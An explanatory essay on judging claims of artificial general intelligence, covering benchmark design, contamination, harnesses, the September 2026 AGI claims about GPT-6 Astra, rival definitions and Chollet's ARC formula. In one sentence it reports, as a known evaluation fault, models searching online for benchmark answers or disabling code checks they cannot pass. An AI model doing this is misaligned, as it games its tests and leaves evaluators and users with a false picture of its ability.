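# Testing claims of artificial general intelligence against tasks the system has not seen

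## From a test score to a claim of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do, or learn to do, roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers disagree about the definition, and some definitions are much stricter than others. An AGI claim is a statement that a named system has reached, or nearly reached, this level. Today, people mostly make such claims about systems built around a large language model, which is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. Its developer has then trained it further to follow instructions, reason at length and use software tools.

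People who make AGI claims often cite test scores as evidence. A genuine score can still be weak evidence, because a system can do well or badly on a test for reasons that have little to do with its general ability. Most of the argument is about generalisation, which means performing well on tasks that differ from those in a system's training or preparation.

### How benchmarks work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, such as two hundred chemistry questions with an answer key. It lets people compare one system with another. Evaluators often give the same tasks to people and use their results as a baseline for the machine's. That baseline depends on who took the test and how they took it. Chemistry professors, for example, would set a much higher baseline than passers-by.

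Machine learning relies on keeping two bodies of data apart. Training data is the material from which a system learns; test data is material that the developer holds back in order to find out what the system learned. A program that learns to grade essays from 9,000 marked scripts, for instance, should face its test on another 1,000 that it has never processed. The separation guards against overfitting. An overfitted model, as the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, has memorised particular features of its training examples and missed the general principles behind them, so it looks good during development and then disappoints on fresh cases. (The foundation runs a series of puzzle and game benchmarks.)

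Contamination occurs when test questions, answers or close copies end up in the training data, which can happen without anyone cheating. If a forum user posts a benchmark's questions with worked solutions, and a developer later collects that forum for training, the model may recall answers that it could not have worked out.

The standard defence is a private test set, whose questions evaluators withhold from developers. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an official example in which developers volunteer models and NIST runs them on "blind" data in a sequestered environment. Keeping questions private is harder when a model runs only on its provider's computers, because the evaluator must send the questions through the provider's interface. The ARC Prize Foundation calls a test set used this way semi-private. Its questions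 stay off the web, but each test sends them to a company such as OpenAI or Google, with a small risk that they leak.

Keeping test questions secret does not stop developers from preparing for them, however. A developer who knows what kind of question to expect can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, then repeat the process. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that this loop can produce millions of tasks, enough that a hidden question will probably resemble one the model has practised. An evaluator can respond by filling the private set with out-of-distribution tasks, which come from a different range of problems than the practice material. For example, an evaluator who publishes puzzles about symmetry might keep puzzles about counting for the private set.

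A test score depends on the test conditions as well as the questions. A harness is the software around a model that sets its instructions, tools and memory during a test. In a long game, the same model could win with a harness that keeps every past move in view and lose with one that discards older moves. So a score measures the model and its harness together. It may even partly reflect human skill, if the person who built the harness included hints about how to play.

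Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, for example to write out pages of intermediate reasoning first. Using more of it usually raises scores and costs more money. Another way to use it is to let the model attempt a problem several times. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 20% chance per try therefore has about an 89% chance over ten tries. Which of these is the right score depends on what the evaluator wanted to know, and a reader who sees only one can easily be misled. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore asks evaluators in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to report the reasoning-effort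 setting beside the result and to document how they combined several attempts into one score.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that top scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models (five, by default) perform statistically alike and are approaching the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated, and there may still be plenty of room for scores to rise. Suppose the five best models score between 95% and 98% on a test of 100 questions. A score of 97% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the order of the five could easily change with another hundred questions of the same kind. A saturated benchmark is no longer useful for ranking systems, but saturation does not establish that they have mastered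 the subject.

### Degrees of novelty

A task can be "unseen" to different degrees. The least novel is a new question of a known type, such as a multiplication with numbers that appear nowhere in the training data, which a system can solve if it has learned the method. A new type of task is more demanding. For example, a system that has only practiced solving equations might have to find the mistake in somebody else's proof. A task that the developer did not foresee either is even more demanding, because nobody could have built in a method or gathered examples for it.

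In 2019 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the first ARC benchmark, distinguished between situations new to a system and situations new to its developer. A chess program with hand-written endgame rules may correctly play a position that has never occurred in any game, because its programmer anticipated that sort of position and supplied the solution. Although the position is new to the program, the intelligence at work is largely the programmer's. Chollet used the term developer-aware generalisation for the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. He also proposed a formal measure of intelligence based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

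It is hard in practice to tell whether a task is new to a large language model. The training data is so vast that the model's developers have read only a small fraction of it, and outsiders know even less about what it contains. A task that surprises the developers may still closely resemble something in the data. A claim that a task is new to a model is therefore usually an estimate, and how reliable it is depends on how the evaluators made the task and how carefully they kept it secret.

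Psychologists draw a related distinction between crystallised and fluid intelligence in humans. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, a study of adolescents, defines crystallised intelligence as knowledge and skills acquired through experience and education, and fluid intelligence as the deliberate solving of novel problems that previously acquired knowledge cannot resolve. Reciting the rules of French grammar draws on crystallised intelligence, while working out the grammar of an invented language from ten sentences draws mostly on fluid intelligence. The definitions have changed little since Raymond Cattell introduced them in the 1940s. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, used the two men's letters to show that Cattell had adopted and renamed Donald Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B".

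In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) argue that current AI evaluations mostly measure crystallised intelligence. The distinction between crystallised and fluid intelligence is helpful, but which one a question measures depends on the test-taker's past experience. A visual puzzle that requires fresh reasoning from most adults is routine for someone who has practised ten thousand like it, and a language model may have had exactly that practice. Psychologists' findings about how human abilities correlate also can't be applied to machines without separate evidence. People who are good at one kind of reasoning puzzle tend to be good at others, but whether the same is true of a given AI system needs to be tested.

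### The four-step inference

An AGI claim that rests on scores asks its audience to accept a chain of reasoning, though whoever makes the claim seldom spells the chain out. It has four steps:

1. The system obtained this score under stated conditions.
2. The score reflects ability, and not preparation for the test or a fault in it.
3. The ability extends to tasks unlike those in the test.
4. Its range is wide enough to meet a stated definition of AGI.

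Testing theorists commonly recommend splitting up the argument like this. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), for example, advises evaluators to state exactly what they intend to infer from a score, then list the conditions under which each part of the inference holds.

Step 1 mostly involves recording the model version, the harness, the number of attempts, and who ran the test. Step 2 is close to what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

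An invented example shows how one step can hold while the next fails. A teacher assembles the year's chemistry exam from the previous five years' papers. One pupil has memorised those papers and gets 95%. Step 1 holds, since she sat the exam without notes and the examiner added up her marks correctly. Step 2 fails, because if the teacher changed the quantities in every question, the pupil would still write down the answers she had memorised. Her classmate also gets 95%, but he used the old papers to learn the methods and can handle new quantities, so step 2 holds for him. The teacher then takes him into the laboratory and asks him to find out what is in an unlabelled bottle, and he doesn't know how to begin. Step 3 fails for him because his ability does not extend beyond the kinds of question he had practised.

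The two pupils got the same mark but knew different things, and it took two different checks to show this. The first pupil failed when the quantities in the questions were changed, but the second would have passed. Likewise, an evaluator who remakes an AI benchmark with new questions of the same type is checking step 2 and learns little about step 3.

A test can also understate ability. Suppose a third pupil understands chemistry well but has recently arrived from abroad and can barely read the language of the exam. Or suppose an automatic marker accepts "0.5" but rejects "½". In either case, a low mark could result from the exam's language or marking rather than from a poor grasp of chemistry. A guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists similar problems in testing AI systems, including a prompt that suits one model but confuses another,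 a refusal that is scored as a wrong answer, and a provider that serves the model in a degraded form. The guide also describes faults that inflate scores, such as a model searching for the benchmark's answers online, or disabling the checks on its code when it cannot make the code pass them.

When a system does well on a familiar test and badly on an unfamiliar one, there are at least two possible explanations. The system may have failed to generalise, or the new test may contain an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Removing the suspected obstacle and rerunning the test can help to decide between them, provided the change does not also do part of the task. A short-sighted pupil can fairly be given glasses for an exam, but not a sheet of worked examples. People often disagree about whether a harness only removes an obstacle or also does part of the task.

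Step 3 faces its own difficulty, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated in the 1950s with a puzzle about emeralds. Every emerald examined so far is green. An emerald counts as "grue" if it is first examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is first examined after that date and is blue. Every emerald examined before the date fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", but the two hypotheses make opposite predictions about emeralds first examined after it. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies the puzzle to AI. A system that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning might have general ability, or it might do well only when the format is familiar, the material overlaps with its training, the problem doesn't change and the task is short. Both descriptions fit all four results. They would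 also fit a pass in a fifth subject tested under the same conditions, so adding subjects cannot by itself settle which is right. An evaluator has to change a suspected condition, for example by giving the system a problem that changes while the system is working on it.

Good evidence for each step may still leave the conclusion unsupported, because all the evidence has to concern the same thing. One team might show that a model's score without tools was legitimate (step 2), and another might show that a later version with a web browser copes with unfamiliar office work (step 3). Even if both studies are sound, they can't be combined into one argument, because they tested different systems. Reynolds suggests checking whether the system, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome or the period changes from each step to the next. Even if nothing changes, doubt accumulates. Somebody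 who is 90% confident of each step, given the steps before it, should be only about 66% confident of all four.

Step 4 needs a definition of AGI that specifies whether strength in one area of ability can make up for absence in another. For example, a system that scores 100% in nine areas and zero in the tenth, learning from experience, averages 90%. Whether that system is nearly AGI or nowhere near it depends on the definition, and further testing cannot settle the question.

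## The AGI claims of September 2026 and the definitions they could be tested against

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can also operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch briefing that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed with the words quoted in the headline of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

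His other remarks were more guarded. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him as saying that anyone who wants to call Astra the first AGI can reasonably do so. He also said that he had once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. The interviewer asked whether a system must keep learning after its training to count as AGI. Brockman answered that what matters is whether it can learn from its user and adapt to that user's needs, and that how it stores memories (in a file of written notes, for instance) is a detail. This was the closest he came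 to a criterion, but he didn't say how much learning would be enough or how anyone could measure it.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes no claim about AGI. It lists dozens of test results, including 98% on a set of research-level mathematics problems and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions (the ARC Prize Foundation measured 62.7% with its standard harness). If broad test scores made Astra AGI, they would do the same for Claude Fable 5.1, which OpenAI's competitor Anthropic released that week. In the same list, Fable 5.1 beats Astra by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, and by 65.7 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests.

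OpenAI also changed five of its published metrics after the launch, according to a Fortune reporter's comparison of archived copies of the announcement, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts. Astra's hallucination rate, which is how often it made things up on an internal test, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. An engineer at another company told Fortune that such figures routinely change in the last hours before a launch, so the changes need not be sinister. But they meant that for a few days readers could not be sure what the system had scored and under what conditions, which is step 1 of the inference from a score to AGI.

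Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, wrote on the social network X that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. Huang credited Astra and promised 400,000 more chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

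Huang had said something similar twice before that year. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang thought AGI in this sense had already been achieved, though he added that Fridman had not required the company to keep its value. In August he told investors on a call that AGI had arrived "for many tasks", but that the industry had not agreed on what intelligence is or how to measure AGI, according to *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026). The three claims are different. The March claim used a criterion that Fridman supplied. The August claim is weak, since a pocket calculator also outperforms people at many tasks. The September claim had no criterion.

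### Replies and later claims

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, answered Huang within hours. He complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). TechSpot (2026) wrote that Huang sounded as though he were trying to sell more chips. His financial interest does not make the claim false, but it is a good reason to want independent evidence.

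The ARC Prize Foundation, which built the test behind OpenAI's most quoted score, did not endorse the AGI claim either. The Next Web quotes the foundation as "not claiming that it is AGI" and its co-founder Mike Knoop as saying that there wasn't enough evidence to call it AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian magazine Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

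The fullest reply came on 10 September from the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject. The Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. The Society therefore compared Astra's known results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, but for several of them it had no Astra results. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell the machine from a person, and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by originating something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Other proposals on the list include making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, earning a university degree and doing the jobs that people are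 paid to do. The coffee test would require a robot as well as a language model, so nobody could run it on Astra alone.

The Society also warned against crediting Astra with another system's work. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem in the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. Reynolds's warning about combining evidence from different systems applies here.

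Neither Brockman nor Huang appears to have withdrawn his statement since. Larger claims followed in November. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses the best humans in virtually every field, so his claim was much stronger than a claim of AGI. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) pointed out that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote slightly more cautiously that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026).

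Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked Musk's claim. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, yet no car can drive itself everywhere, despite billions of hours of training data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also printed a reader's retort that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. Both have a point, because how efficient the teenager looks, and how a machine compares, depends on whether one counts only the driving lessons, as LeCun does, or everything the learner has ever seen, as the reader does.

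OpenAI took a different line on 30 November, when Brockman and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in an essay on limits to superintelligence that AI developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the two men favour perplexity as the main measure for these thresholds, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. It would not directly show which tasks a system can do.

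By late 2026 Astra was no longer the newest model. Zvi's *AI #195* reported the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which were roughly level on broad indices. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, asked whether Fable 5.2 counted as AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Unlike Brockman and Huang, he began by defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He then gave Fable 5.2 jobs from different fields. It turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console with six games, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for doing so. It also planned a business after reading the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick concluded that the model was "almost" AGI, and called the result jagged AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many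 tasks. He ran these trials himself and had no human experts do the same jobs for comparison, but his argument is explicit enough for a critic to say which part is wrong.

### Most economically valuable work

Definitions of AGI have differed over which humans and which tasks set the standard. A 1997 definition required a system that could be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence (quoted in a briefing by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities). Some years later, a group of researchers defined AGI as an AI that could reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can. Fortune (2025) notes the problem of who decides which humans are competent, and that others have since raised the standard from competent people to experts.

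OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To meet this definition, a system would have to do more than half of such work better than people do, and without much supervision. Whether it does can depend on whether work is measured by hours or by pay. Suppose an economy has only clerks and engineers, and the clerks work 60% of the hours and earn 40% of the wages. A system that outperforms every clerk and no engineer would outperform humans at most of the work by hours, but at less than half of it by pay. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised a related objection, telling Information Age that deciding what counts as economically valuable is a value judgement.

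OpenAI's Charter does not say who decides whether AGI has been achieved. For several years the question had legal consequences, because OpenAI's and Microsoft's rights under their contract would change once AGI existed. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Stratechery's interviewer believed that they had since removed AGI from the agreement. If so, nobody is responsible for deciding.

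People have already interpreted this definition in opposite ways. Around the end of 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, a model much weaker than Astra, was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed and called for clearer milestones. The relevant evidence for Astra comes from tests of office and professional tasks. OpenAI reports scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Neither score measures how often Astra beats a human worker, and neither test samples the whole economy. Establishing that Astra meets the Charter's definition would require a survey of human work that nobody has carried out.

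### Google DeepMind's levels and cognitive framework

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes rating how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. Performance has five levels. An Emerging system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better. A Competent system reaches at least the median of adults who have the skill in question. The thresholds for Expert and Virtuoso are the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general form. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso. To qualify for the general form, a system must perform at that level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

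This scheme can resolve some disputes about AGI. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as Emerging AGI in 2023, so someone who means only this level can correctly say that AGI is here, but could have said so in 2023. Competent AGI would be a much bigger claim, and is probably what most people took Huang's post to mean. To support that claim for Astra, someone would have to choose a wide range of tasks, test skilled adults on each one, and show that Astra reaches their median on enough of the tasks. The paper doesn't specify which tasks to include, what proportion a system must master, or who should judge. No one appears to have rated Astra on these levels.

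Google DeepMind tried to fill part of the gap in March 2026 with a cognitive framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It lists ten abilities: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), problem solving, social cognition, and executive functions such as planning. The evaluator gives the system and a representative sample of adults the same held-out tasks for each ability, then works out where the system falls in the human distribution. The resulting profile has one position per ability, so a system might outperform 95% of adults in reasoning but only 20% in learning.

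Most of these abilities still lack good tests. Google DeepMind opened a prize competition to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where it thought the gaps were largest. Until someone runs a full set of tests on both Astra and a suitable sample of people, the framework can only show which measurements are missing.

### Learning as efficiently as a person

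The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. This definition comes from François Chollet's work on skill acquisition. It differs in kind from the Charter's because it depends on how much preparation a system needs to learn the next skill. If a developer spent an enormous amount preparing a system for legal work and the system then outperformed lawyers, that would count in full under the Charter's definition but for little under ARC Prize's.

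No test can cover "any skill", because there are far too many skills. Chollet has proposed continuing to look for tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, and accepting that AGI has arrived when nobody can find any more. Walsh's bet on the eight-year-old is an informal version of the same search. Under this approach, one good counterexample can refute a claim of AGI, while success on any one benchmark can only make the claim more plausible. Anyone can look for these tasks, but it is unclear who decides when the search is over.

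Astra's results are most relevant to this definition. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the top models scored below 1%, and Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor. Scores then improved rapidly, and Astra used fewer moves than the median human baseline on 96% of the game levels. But the AGI Society notes that the foundation had cautioned against treating saturation of the benchmark as proof of AGI. Learning unfamiliar games quickly is one skill, or perhaps one family of skills. By this definition Astra has made a real advance, but the search for tasks it fails has only just begun.

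### Ten tasks, of which eight

Marcus prefers to use a list of tasks. At the end of 2024 he made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed on ten tasks, and AGI Society reports that they regard success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

To complete the ten tasks, a system must follow a new film and a new novel well enough to answer questions about characters and motives. It must write biographies without obvious inventions and legal briefs without invented cases. It must also learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description, and turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. With little or no human help, it must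 write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays that could win an Oscar, and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Because three of the ten tasks require prize-worthy work, a system that succeeds at eight must complete at least one of those three. Hardly any human could pass. Forrester therefore objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and adds that Marcus had previously helped develop a different definition and shifted to his own list once Astra appeared. The objection has some force against using the list as a definition. But Marcus and Brundage fixed the list in 2024, long before Astra, so Marcus can't have designed it to exclude this model. One could also accept eight successes as strong evidence of generality without treating fewer as evidence against it.

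Nobody has published a ruling on Astra. Its ARC-AGI-3 results are relevant to the video-game task. Its part in formalising OpenAI's proof is relevant to the mathematical one, although the bet is about arbitrary proofs from the literature, not one chosen by the developer. The tasks that forbid invented facts look harder. The Next Web reports that Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra on its knowledge benchmark, down from 92% for the previous model. A version that can look things up might do much better. There is no formal test for the tasks on books and screenplays.

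### Ten domains and one average

The definition Marcus had helped to develop appears in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten domains taken from a widely used psychological theory of how human abilities divide up. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth up to ten percentage points, for a maximum score of 100%.

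GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%. The gain was uneven, and both models score zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but seven out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning and three out of ten for speed. No total for Astra appears to exist, and its launch results can't supply one because they leave out several domains.

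Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Brockman about memory. They regard it as a workaround when a model makes up for missing long-term memory by keeping a huge amount of text in its context window, and they doubt that this can replace the ability. Brockman regards the storage method as a detail, provided the system learns from its user. An evaluator could narrow the disagreement by having Astra work at an unfamiliar job for several months with its written notes, then comparing its improvement with that of a new employee. If the notes work as well as the employee's memory, a score of zero for long-term memory becomes harder to justify.

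A separate problem is that the result depends on how the domain scores are combined. The invented system described earlier, with full marks in nine domains and nothing for long-term memory storage, averages 90%. If the score is that of the weakest domain, the same system gets 0%. If a system must pass eight domains, as in the bet, this one qualifies because it passes nine. A second system with 60% in every domain would rank below the first by average, 90% to 60%, but above it by weakest domain, 60% to 0%.

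Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. Fares Fourati took the criticism further in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). He argues that an average assumes compensability, meaning that exceptional ability in one domain can make up for failure in another, and that general intelligence should instead require sufficient competence in all of them.

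The weakest-domain rule is also flawed, because it gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero despite the progress between them. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives a total between those of the other two rules, but it can change sharply when a score is near zero. The invented system gets 0% by this method, and if its memory score rose from 0% to 10%, its total would rise to 79%. Fourati calculates the total under a range of rules, from the ordinary average to ones that heavily penalize low scores, and combines the results. This lowers GPT-5's total from 57% to about 24%. Fourati's figure is more informative than the lowest score alone, but it depends on the range of rules he chose. The ten separate scores are more useful than any single total for someone who wants to know what a system can do.

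### Whether human-level AI is already here

Some academics who have no commercial stake in AI models think the AGI claim is true. In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued that current AI already has human-level general intelligence. They think people set the bar too high, since no individual human is good at everything. They say general intelligence requires breadth and enough depth, but not perfection, mastery of every field or a human-like way of thinking. As evidence, they cite AI's performance across many fields and an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of their conversations. They also argue that we infer intelligence in other people from what they do, and should treat machines the same way.

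If they are right, AGI arrived well before Astra and before OpenAI announced the "AGI era". Their argument therefore supports Huang's conclusion but not his reason for it.

Marcus and two colleagues replied in *Nature* and, at greater length, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus). They argue that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with the real-world flexibility that has historically been central to the idea of AGI. Exam results are also harder to interpret for machines than for people. Someone who passes a medical exam has probably not read every published exam question, and her examiners know a great deal about what other people who passed could go on to do. Neither can be assumed for a language model. Chen and colleagues have a fair answer to critics who demand perfection, but a weaker one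 to this objection. The two sides should expect different results on problems that nobody has prepared a system for, so tests of that kind are the most useful evidence for settling the dispute.

A third group would rather drop the question. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus. Researchers who say they are working towards AGI may have different goals, and the shared word hides the value judgements behind them. The paper recommends pursuing several more specific goals and having a wider range of people choose them. Cotra similarly calls for clearer milestones. The history of Huang's three claims suggests that the term does create an illusion of consensus. But attempts to define AGI have also produced specific tests that might not otherwise exist, and people can use these whether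 or not they care about the term.

The table sets out what each definition would require and how far the evidence on Astra goes.

| Definition | Test | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | None specified; would need a comparison with workers across the economy | Partial success on tests of office and professional tasks | Not shown |
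| *Levels of AGI*, at the Competent level: median skilled adult or better on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Tasks and required proportion left open | No published rating | Unknown; ChatGPT already counted as Emerging in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind's cognitive framework: position among adults in ten abilities | Held-out tasks with a representative human sample; many still to be written | No published profile | Unknown |
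| ARC Prize: acquires any human skill as efficiently as a human | Continuing search for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Strong progress; not shown |
| Marcus and Brundage: at least eight of ten tasks | Ruling by a panel of judges | Relevant results on games and formal proofs; no ruling | Not shown |
| *A Definition of AGI*: matches a well-educated adult in ten domains | Ten equally weighted scores | No published total; GPT-5 had 57%, with zero for memory storage | Unknown |

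## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: puzzles designed to resist preparation

The ARC Prize Foundation's definition of AGI and its first two benchmarks grew out of *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce it with data or prior knowledge. Chollet's extreme example of using data is a hashtable, which stores a ready-made answer for each situation. A table containing the best move for every position in a game would play perfectly, but it would be useless as soon as someone changed a rule. A programmer uses prior knowledge when writing out a winning strategy by hand. ARC Prize warns on its website that producing skill in either way "masks a system's own generalization power".

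Chollet concluded that a measure of intelligence should account for how a system acquired its skill. He proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

### The formula

Without some of its subscripts, Chollet's formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks in the scope of [ *w* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

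The sum Σ runs over every curriculum *C*, or course of training, that would bring the system up to the required skill. Several of the terms are amounts of information. Chollet measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. By this measure, a million zeros contain far less information than a million random digits, because a very short program can print the zeros.

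- The scope is the set of tasks that matter for the comparison. The same system can have a high value over one scope and a low value over another.
- *θ* is the level of skill that the system has to reach on a task, and *w* is how much the task counts. Whoever uses the formula has to choose the weights.
- *p*(*C*) is the probability of a given curriculum.
- *GD* is generalisation difficulty, the share of a good solution that remains unexplained even by the shortest program that handles all the training examples perfectly. If that program also copes with the test, *GD* is 0. If the training examples are almost no help with the test, it is close to 1.
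- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training starts.
- *E* stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during training, as a fraction of the same total. Repeating something that it already knows adds nothing.

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game and both end up winning 80% of their games, so *θ* is 0.8 for each. A benchmark that reported only the win rate would score them equally. The game has a weight of 1, each system has only one possible curriculum, and both start with priors of 0.1. System A plays 20 practice games, which give it experience of 0.2. System B plays 200,000, which give it 0.7. If *GD* is 0.5 for both, A's value is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.2), or about 1.33, and B's is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.7), or 0.5. The true difference is probably larger, because B's practice games will have included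 nearly every kind of hand. Its *GD* might therefore be only 0.1, which would reduce its value to 0.1.

Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the shortest program for an arbitrary job, and the formula needs several such programs for every task. It also requires a list of all possible curricula and their probabilities. For a large language model, outsiders can't even estimate *P* and *E* well, because they don't know what was in the training data.

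One could also object to the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but still treats such efficiency as a manifestation of intelligence. This weaker claim is enough to make efficiency worth testing, but not to show that an inefficient learner can't be AGI.

### How ARC approximates it

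Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the foundation now calls ARC-AGI-1, to hold the unmeasurable terms roughly constant. Its puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and counting, which children normally have by age four. That keeps the useful priors about equal for people and machines. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which keeps experience low, and follows its own logic, so solving one should help little with the next. Evaluators keep the test puzzles secret, so the developer shouldn't be able to anticipate them. If this works, the percentage of puzzles solved can stand in for the formula.

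Chollet acknowledged that the approximation was rough. ARC did not measure how much generalisation each puzzle required, and he had not established that ARC scores were a valid measure of intelligence. The approximation also works only if the test-taker has not practised. A model trained on a million similar puzzles has a much larger *P*, but its score would not show this.

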